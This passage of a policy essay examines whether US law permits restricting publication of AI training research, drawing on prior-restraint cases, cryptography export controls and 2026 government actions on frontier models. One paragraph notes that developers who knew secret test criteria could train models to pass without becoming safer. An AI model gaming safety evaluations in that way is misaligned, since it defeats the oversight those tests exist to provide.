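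Mark and Scher attribute those words to the whole Court, which slightly overstates the words' authority, but three other justices were at least as strict. Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed no such order, and William Brennan wanted proof of something comparable to endangering a ship already at sea. Thurgood Marshall, the sixth member of the majority, relied on Congress's refusal to give the president this power. His reasoning leaves open how he would have ruled if Congress had passed a law granting it.

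### The hydrogen bomb article

Such a law existed in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had figured out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works and written about it for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine. The National Research Council notes that he used public sources. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act and asked a federal court to stop its publication.

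Judge Robert Warren agreed. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking publication would seriously damage the magazine's rights, but wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war. He saw the Pentagon Papers as different because they were mostly history, and publishing them threatened little more than embarrassment. He gave most weight to the fact that a specific statute applied to the magazine's article.

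The injunction lasted until September, when a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that autumn. No appeals court reviewed Warren's reasoning.

The *Progressive* case is the best precedent for supporters of AI restrictions. Morland was a private citizen, and any harm from his article was years away, because a country would still have had to build the bomb. Warren evidently did not read "immediate" strictly. But he was one trial judge, whose ruling binds no other court, and the destructive power of a hydrogen bomb was already well known.

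The case also shows that a government can gain from a lawsuit it may eventually lose, since the suit delayed the article by about half a year. That delay matters little for a weapon that takes a decade to build. It could matter more in AI, where the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by perhaps four to eight months. A government that held up a paper on training methods for half a year might get most of the benefit it wanted before any appeals court ruled.

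Restraints on publication can last for years. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take its files for 3D-printed guns off the internet because they might need an export licence. The company sued, but the courts refused to suspend the rules while the case continued. It then asked the Supreme Court to consider whether the arms export rules impose a prior restraint on "pure speech" (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2017), but the Court declined to hear the case. The company reached a settlement only in 2018.

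### The Justice Department's advice on cryptography

In 1978 President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, asked government lawyers whether the arms export rules could lawfully cover papers on ciphers. John Harmon, who led the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, replied in May. He concluded that the rules imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas without meaningful safeguards, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*.

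Harmon thought the licensing scheme might survive with two changes, as his successor, Theodore Olson, recalled in the Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981). Officials would need more precise standards for granting licences, and the government would have to seek a prompt court ruling whenever they refused one. These requirements are close to those *Freedman* imposed on film censors.

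Olson distinguished between helping a particular foreign firm and informing an audience. He relied on a case against Edler Industries, an aerospace company that had sent technical data to a French firm after the State Department refused it a licence. The appeals court ordered a new trial under a narrower reading of the rules, but accepted that the government could require a licence for this kind of assistance. Olson contrasted the company with a university lecturer who has no link to any foreign enterprise but knows that someone may take the information abroad and use it to make weapons. He called this "the difference between conspiracy and assembly, incitement and informing." In his view, the government generally could not require the lecturer to get a licence, except in extreme cases such as passing important military information to an enemy for current use.

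A computer scientist presenting a new training method at a conference is in much the same position as Olson's lecturer. The State Department responded to the objection by exempting universities' full-time foreign employees. Justice Department lawyers replied in *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) that a researcher would still need permission to share technical data with a foreign student, a part-time colleague, a visitor at a seminar or a friend. Under such a rule, many American AI laboratories would need permission to hold a group meeting.

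The three opinions do not bind courts, and a later administration could withdraw them. The State Department also read them narrowly. It told Philip Karn, an engineer who wanted to export a disk of encryption programs, that the opinions covered technical information about cryptography but not software that could encrypt messages. The department had already let him export a book containing the same programs in print.

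### Encryption code in court

Daniel Bernstein challenged that distinction. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export the paper, the program's source code (the text that programmers write and read) or the instructions. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, Patel (1996) ruled that the licensing rules for encryption software were an unlawful prior restraint. After the Commerce Department took over the rules, Patel ruled against the new version in 1997. She held that Bernstein could challenge the new rules as a whole because they were directed at "applied scientific research and discourse."

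Barnes Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations* (2003) reports that on 6 May 1999 an appeals panel upheld her ruling by two votes to one. Later that year the full court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the decision, so it is not binding. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the larger panel had ruled. Mark and Scher say that the government withdrew the case, but it was the court that withdrew the opinion.

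Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a licence, but that he needed one for the electronic version. In *Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, his lawyers argued that licensing imposed a prior restraint and infringed his academic freedom. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The court did not strike down the rules, which had changed during the case, and sent the case back to the trial court because of those changes.

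*Junger* remains good law in four states, but the government has never won the right to require a license for an ordinary scientific paper. Late in Bernstein's case, the government's lawyers insisted that the rules did not restrict publishing academic work on cryptography at all. They were defending control over programs that a computer could run, and a ban on AI papers would go well beyond that.

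### From ciphers to training methods

Mark and Scher apply these cases to AI by separating a model's algorithms from its weights. Engineers write algorithms as text, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses, so Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects them. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, which are trillions of numbers that nobody discusses one by one. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, and say the *Bernstein* appeals panel refused to protect object code.

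The comparison is reasonable but has less support than its proponents suggest. Bernstein's case concerned source code, so the panel expressed no opinion on object code. In 2001 another appeals court held that a program for unlocking DVDs could be speech even though it also made a computer do something. The court still upheld an order against posting the program, because the order was aimed at the program's function. A court could likewise treat weights as speech that the government may restrict.

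The legal status of weights matters little for a publication ban, since researchers describe their methods in English and equations. A government could probably stop someone from posting weights or working code more easily than from explaining how they were made. A good engineer can often rebuild the code from the explanation.

Mark and Scher think that classifying private research and enforcing the secrecy would be a classic prior restraint, which has to pass the Pentagon Papers test. They wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet shown the destructive power that nuclear weapons had when the government restricted nuclear research.

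Any damage from publishing a paper that shows how to train a model with half the computation would be irreparable, since nobody can recall a published method. But the damage would be neither direct nor immediate, because a foreign laboratory would have to test the method at scale and spend months training a model, and somebody would then have to do harm with that model. It would also be far from certain, since the method might fail at full scale.

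A paper on how to break a cipher in current use would come much closer to meeting the test. An enemy with recordings of encrypted messages could start reading them as soon as it had the necessary computing power. A ban on the kind of "blockbuster" paper the NSA once feared may therefore have had a stronger legal basis than a ban on anything published about training AI.

Government lawyers could answer with *The Progressive*, where the harm was also indirect and distant. They could also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a human rights group to teach peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations. Mark and Scher point out that the government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. They use the case to defend licensing of AI models, but it fits papers less well, because the Court stressed that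 the ban covered only help coordinated with those organisations and left people free to speak independently. Olson had distinguished Edler from the lecturer in much the same way.

Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect academic research more firmly than company research, which might count as a less protected form of speech. Olson's opinion casts doubt on this. He wrote that commercial speech is speech that proposes a sale, and that scientists' speech does not become commercial just because they charge for information. A company paper explaining a training method would normally have the same protection as a professor's. A company report promoting a new model might have less, since Olson thought the government could probably require a license for technical material used in sales. In practice, it is easier to stop companies from publishing mainly because they seldom want to publish.

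### What Congress could change

No agency now has the authority to classify private AI research, according to Mark and Scher. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Mark and Scher concluded that the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that President Biden used in his 2023 order on AI, helps the president obtain supplies, not suppress research.

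The contrary view is that the government could restrict publication without a new statute. Export control laws already let the president regulate technical information, and the exemption for published research is in agency regulations, which an agency could narrow. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security. An administration willing to go to court might try this route, though it would face Harmon's objections.

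A statute would improve the government's chances, judging by Marshall's reasoning in 1971 and Warren's in 1979, but it would still have to comply with the First Amendment. Congress would also have to choose between precision and speed, because courts want clear licensing standards and AI methods change quickly. According to Mark and Scher, an important new regulation can need two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and another 30 to 60 days for public comment, which could take eight months, not counting drafting. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure. That would let the agency update its standards faster but give authors less warning of what they may not publish.

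Congress could instead punish authors after publication. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Justice Department lawyers advised in a second 1981 opinion that punishment could cover far more speech than licensing could. They thought a licensing requirement would probably survive in court only where the harm was grave enough to meet the Pentagon Papers test. The threat of prison might deter a cautious professor, but it could not make a method secret again once she had published it. The law would still have to specify which methods it covered, or a court might strike it down as too vague.

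### People who have already agreed

The government has much more power over people who have accepted its terms. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had signed an agreement to let the agency review anything he wrote about it, but in 1977 he published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court nevertheless made him hand over all his profits from the book and submit future manuscripts for review. It ruled six to three without hearing oral argument, and dealt with the First Amendment in a footnote.

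Some proposals would give security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs. If the accompanying agreements resembled Snepp's, thousands of engineers might have to submit their papers for government review, a requirement that a publication law could not easily impose. The reviewers' power to delete material would still be limited. In a 1972 case about another former CIA officer, Victor Marchetti, an appeals court held that the agency could suppress only classified information that was not already public. The government usually cannot classify a method that a private company developed with its own money, so reviewers might have no lawful basis for deleting anything from an engineer's paper on such a method.

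Funding research gives the government less secure control over publication than granting a clearance does. The waiting period in Leonard Adleman's 1980 grant was never challenged in court. In 1991 Stanford challenged a clause in a federal contract for research on an artificial heart device, which required its scientists to get approval before publishing preliminary findings. A federal judge struck down the clause as an unconstitutional restraint. He was a trial judge, so his ruling didn't bind other courts, and a clause based on national security might have fared better. An agency can still decline to fund a project, since nobody has a right to a grant.

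An engineer at an AI company who lacks a clearance usually has no confidentiality agreement with the government, but he does have one with his employer. If officials persuade the company to keep a method secret, its confidentiality agreements will bind everyone who knows it, and no court will consider whether publication would endanger the country.

A professor without a clearance or a federal grant has made no such promise, and her university generally cannot order her to keep a result quiet. Harmon's opinion was about scientists like her, who worked without government supervision or support. To stop her from publishing, an agency would have to convince a judge that her paper would cause harm close to the loss of a troopship. Yet a publication rule would be aimed mainly at people like her, because they are the ones who want to publish.

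## Who would enforce a restriction, and by what means

To enforce a limit on publishing AI methods, an agency would have to learn of a paper before it appeared, judge how much it would help a foreign laboratory, and stop an author who refused to cooperate. No US agency can do all of this for AI today, though several can do part of it. In 2026 the government used some of its powers on AI companies, but nearly every action concerned finished models, not research papers.

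### What each possible enforcer can do now

The NSA knows more about codes than any other agency, but it has no general power to regulate private researchers. It can ask the patent office for a secrecy order, classify work it has paid for, and set encryption rules for the government's most sensitive networks. Otherwise it has to ask for cooperation. Its reviews of cryptography papers in the 1980s depended on the authors' consent, and press reports also describe its approach to OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 as a request. A presidential memo of June 2026 told national security agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The agencies can do that without any power over what the companies publish.

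The Commerce Department can block exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security. It also has a small centre that tests AI models but cannot block a company's actions. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

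The Energy Department has the strongest legal authority, under the Atomic Energy Act, but only over nuclear information, which its specialists can recognise. It also gives outside scientists time on its supercomputers and could attach conditions, though a group that disliked the conditions could rent chips elsewhere.

Research funders learn about academic work earliest because they read the proposal before the research begins. The National Science Foundation could show AI proposals to another agency, as it did with cryptography proposals, but the 1985 policy on fundamental research would keep it from writing informal limits into grants. Funders also have no control over a company that pays for its own experiments, and companies developed most of the methods on Barnett's list.

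The companies are best equipped to enforce a restriction. They know what their staff are writing, can tell which methods matter, and have confidentiality agreements that courts will uphold. But they have less reason to suppress a paper that would only help foreign rivals catch up with the country as a whole, so the government might have to press them to do so.

Government contracts are one way to enforce a restriction. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic had insisted on limits for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, Harris and Cho report that one court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another that lets the Pentagon remove the company's products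 from its systems. The dispute did not involve publication, but any AI company that gets an informal request from the government now knows that a disagreement could lose it federal business.

### Export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of civilian goods, software and technical information that could have military uses. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the recipient and the intended use. A deliberate violation can bring up to twenty years in prison. Congress exempted these decisions from most of the procedures that slow other regulations, including public comment and much of the usual court review. The bureau can also notify a single company by letter that a product now needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia in 2022 for two data-centre chips.

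If an engineer in California explains a controlled technology to a foreign colleague, U.S. export rules treat this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign for this purpose. The rule covers technical information and source code, but not compiled programs.

Two exemptions cover most academic work. One is for published information, which includes anything in a public library, on an open website or in a talk at an open conference. It also lets authors send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors and referees if they intend to publish it. The other is for fundamental research, and scientists lose it if they accept limits on publication. Work that authors voluntarily submit to government review stays exempt if they release it as the review permits.

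A Chinese doctoral student at an American university can work on a new training method without a licence if her group plans to publish it. This exemption does not cover secret code that a company lends the group, so the university would need a licence to show her that code if it were on the control list. If she later joined the company, the same would apply to its unpublished methods.

A company that keeps a training method secret cannot claim either exemption. If the method were on the list, the company might need licences to discuss it with some of its own engineers, but publishing the method would remove that requirement. Export controls therefore mainly affect methods that companies already keep secret and hardly affect papers.

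Export controls probably do not reach training methods yet, since no entry on the Commerce Control List appears to cover general techniques for training language models. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added an entry for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule. The entry did not cover weights that a developer had published. An entry for methods would be harder to write, because it would have to describe them precisely enough for companies to obey, and that description could reveal a secret technique.

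### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had just widely released Fable, a limited version, but had restricted Mythos, the stronger model, to selected users because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws.

The order required Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using either model. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), the company complied by switching off both models for every customer. It probably had little choice, since a company that sells access over the internet seldom knows its customers' citizenship. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after about nineteen days.

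The order seems to have gone further than the usual rule on foreign nationals, because a customer who queries a model receives answers, not source code or a description of how the model works. An official could reply that the answers from this kind of model are themselves dangerous. The day before the order, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, attributing the claim to the head of the NSA.

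Anthropic said the security issue the government had raised did not justify the order. More than 100 security specialists, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to withdraw it. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good." Many of the specialists already used other models for the same work. If they were right, the order took a tool away from defenders without keeping the capability from attackers.

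Defense One (2026) relayed a report that the NSA's red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses, had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through an Anthropic programme for selected organisations. The agency best able to judge what the model could do therefore depended on the developer's permission to run it.

Nothing in the accounts of the order suggests that it would have stopped Anthropic from publishing a paper on how it trained Mythos. A foreign laboratory with enough chips might have learned more from such a paper than from using the model.

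### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the controls on Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the NSA-led review of new models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the government has thirty days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using the framework as a mandatory licence or permit.

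The NSA's director decides which models the review covers, using classified tests of their capabilities. Earlier federal policy instead set a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. A company can work out before training whether it will cross such a threshold, but it cannot predict the result of a secret test on a model it has not yet trained.

A compute threshold becomes less effective as better methods let developers do more with less computation. At the rate of progress reported in the RAND study, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations one year needs only about 3.6 × 10²⁵ the next, well under the American threshold. De Mooy adds that adjustments after the main training run can change what a model can do without adding much to the total. A test of capability avoids both problems, which is a good reason for the director's role, though not for keeping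 the criteria secret.

The government was already intervening while the group worked on the framework. In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The limited release lasted two weeks. De Mooy complains that nobody had defined when the review period began, what could extend it or what would happen when it ended.

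### The secret framework

The group met its 1 August deadline. The White House then declined to disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, when Conner listed the open questions, including whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It appears to have stayed unpublished since.

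De Mooy accepts that a government may examine dangerous models before release, but objects to how much officials can decide without explaining themselves. A developer cannot appeal a decision it does not understand, and the government has published no criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations that get early access. Days after the order, the administration reportedly told Commerce's testing centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, so the public lost a source of information at a time when the government was learning more.

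The secrecy may also favour large companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely missing from the preview given to the biggest companies, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the text published. A company that has read the rules can plan its next model around them, while a smaller one may learn of them only when officials contact it.

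In early September a nonprofit watchdog sued in federal court in Washington, accusing the administration of failing to hand over information about a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes fears that the secrecy could hide corruption or manipulation of AI models, and cites criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy. The suit concerns records, so a win would probably produce documents but leave the review in place. The court seems not to have ruled by early December.

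One argument for keeping the tests secret is that if developers knew exactly what the NSA measured, they could train a model to pass without making it safer, and foreign states would learn which capabilities worried the agency. Boak gave a similar reason for his silence about the government's encryption standard. Defenders of secrecy can also argue that participation is voluntary, so the framework doesn't take away anyone's right to release a model.

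De Mooy concedes that the test methods should stay classified, but she points out that for decades the government published the key lengths at which encryption products needed an export licence while keeping its assessment methods secret. Her argument is convincing for deadlines and appeals, which reveal nothing about a test, but less so for the list of dangerous capabilities, because an adversary could learn from a new entry what the NSA had just seen a model do.

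The claim that the review is voluntary seems weaker after June. De Mooy suspects that companies comply because resisting would hurt them more, and Anthropic's customers had seen how suddenly a government order could cut off their access.

### Events since October

The administration's newer measures rely mostly on the companies. On 29 September six of them signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the controls and submit to outside audits. On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of independent board committees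 by 31 January 2027. The auditors will look at how models behave. An auditor inside a company could in principle check outgoing papers too, but the accord does not include that.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would make model review compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to their most powerful models, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would have thirty days to review a model and could take up to thirty more, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, which is close to the default De Mooy had asked for. Of the 2026 measures, this one would give the government the most information about how companies train their models, though companies could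 still publish their methods.

The NSA's reported request that OpenAI and Anthropic pause their cryptography research went furthest, because it concerned research itself. Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, notes that the New York Times and the Financial Times both reported the request, and that Anthropic's published work on lattices was not the reason for it. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that leading AI companies had privately told the government about unknown weaknesses in current encryption.

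Officials and companies then shared the secret selectively. The National's *US tech companies call for adoption of advanced encryption* (2026) reported that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing but could not give all the details yet. A reviewer of AI methods would have to arrange roughly the same kind of sharing to keep a discovery from foreign laboratories without also denying it to American ones. It was easier with encryption because the companies that needed to know were preparing a defence and had no reason to compete over the information.

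| 2026 | Government action | Force | What it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Models before release |
| 12–30 June | Export controls on Anthropic | Binding | Use of two models |
| Late June | Request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 | Request | Which customers got the model first |
| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary | Companies' internal controls and audits |
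| 10 November | American AI Security Act | Bill before Congress | Models and information about their training |
| Reported 3 December | NSA request on cryptography | Request | Research on one subject |

### Whether the conditions of the 1980s hold for AI

Wallerstein thought review worked in cryptography because the field was tiny and published little, the reviewing agency was expert, and troublesome papers were rare. AI is a large field that publishes a lot, and it has no comparably expert reviewing agency. Nobody knows whether troublesome papers are also rare in AI.

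| Feature | Cryptography in 1982 | AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | A few dozen, most of them working colleagues | Tens of thousands relevant to frontier development, by Scher's estimate |
| Papers a year | Fewer than 100 | About 1,570 on generative AI from six universities and five companies alone |
| Reviewing agency | The NSA, which made and broke codes itself | None that builds frontier models |
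| Problem papers | 2 of about 46 | Unknown |

The number of papers comes from Strauss and colleagues, whose count leaves out most of the field. Even so, the reading itself would be affordable. If two experts each spent a day on every paper, the work would take about 3,140 working days a year, or 14 full-time reviewers. At $300,000 each, including overheads, they would cost a little over $4 million, less than half of CAISI's budget. If the whole field published ten times as much, the cost would be about $43 million, a small sum for a national security programme.

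Hiring people who could judge the papers would be much harder. The NSA uses AI heavily and, according to the New York Times, has spent months testing encryption standards with it. But using a model teaches a reviewer little about which training techniques will work on ten thousand chips. The people with that knowledge work for the companies, and no company would want a competitor's engineer to read its unpublished papers.

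When cryptography was a field of a few dozen colleagues, the NSA could learn who was working on what and settle a problem by telephone. AI has far more researchers, and they often post manuscripts on public servers before a journal or conference has accepted them. A government reviewer who relied on journals to learn of new AI papers would often be weeks late.

How rare problem papers are depends on what the reviewing agency counts as a problem. An agency that screened AI papers for cheaper training methods would flag a large share of the field, but one that screened for help with building weapons would miss nearly every algorithmic insight.

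The conditions of the 1980s fit one part of today's AI work quite well, the search for new attacks on ciphers. Few laboratories have used AI to find such attacks, the NSA understands the results, and important discoveries are still uncommon. A review system like that of the 1980s could probably handle them, and the events of late 2026 suggest that an informal version already exists.

### How to find hidden research

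Scher designed his catalogue of verification measures for an international halt, but it is also a useful guide to what a single government could attempt. It has twelve measures for declared organisations, eight for finding secret projects, five for monitoring computer chips, and three for limiting the spread of methods and capable models.

Small experiments are very hard to detect. Eight H100 chips, enough for about half of the methods Barnett studied, fit in one server that draws about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. The experiment would need only a small, well-cooled space, whereas a centrifuge plant needs a large building and special materials.

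Testing the result at full scale would be far more visible, so Scher, like the draft agreement, relies on inspectors to look for unfamiliar methods in large training runs. Governments would first have to locate most of the world's AI chips, which they have not done.

For prepublication review, Scher suggests that the authorities could use software to screen papers quickly. He notes that computer scientists sometimes add code to public repositories as they write it, and that this would have to change in the restricted areas. Otherwise, a method could be online for months before a reviewer saw the finished paper.

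Review also does nothing about people who choose not to submit. Scher considers three kinds of violators: secret state projects, established companies that generally obey the law, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. Prepublication review mainly prevents mistakes by the law-abiding companies. For secret projects, he relies mostly on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. He suggests copying the American securities regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

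Some of his other measures also have American precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and company executives personally certify their financial reports under threat of prosecution. Congress could adapt either to AI without an international agreement. Scher expects automated review of company code to be among the best tools, since a program could report a suspected violation without showing the rest of the code to a human. He also warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

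Scher recommends that inspectors read the open literature, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it looks for signs of undeclared nuclear work. This is an argument against banning publication while letting the experiments continue, because the authorities would lose one of the easiest ways to learn who was doing what.

AI systems that do research themselves would make a restriction harder to enforce, since anyone with suitable hardware can copy a model. Scher thinks that once models can replace the experts, a secret project will need only computing power. He adds, in the government's favour, that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people.

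### What no US agency can reach

No American agency has legal control over a paper that researchers in Beijing or Paris write from their own experiments and post on a foreign server. Export controls can apply to American technology abroad, but they do not cover a method that foreign researchers discovered on their own.

Restrictions are harder to enforce on multinational companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so American officials who wanted to stop one of its British teams from publishing would have to persuade the parent company or the British government. No agency can recover model weights that people have already downloaded.

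The government could ask other countries to adopt the same limits. The closest precedent Scher gives for controlling a type of software is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export control lists and added "intrusion software" to them in 2013. China is not a member. The group's rules also exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, so its members would have to change those exemptions before they could use the arrangement to restrict papers.

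If only the United States restricted publication, American laboratories could keep reading foreign papers while foreign laboratories lost access to some American ones. That might suit the US government for a while, but other governments could respond with their own bans. American developers would then lose access to work like DeepSeek's.
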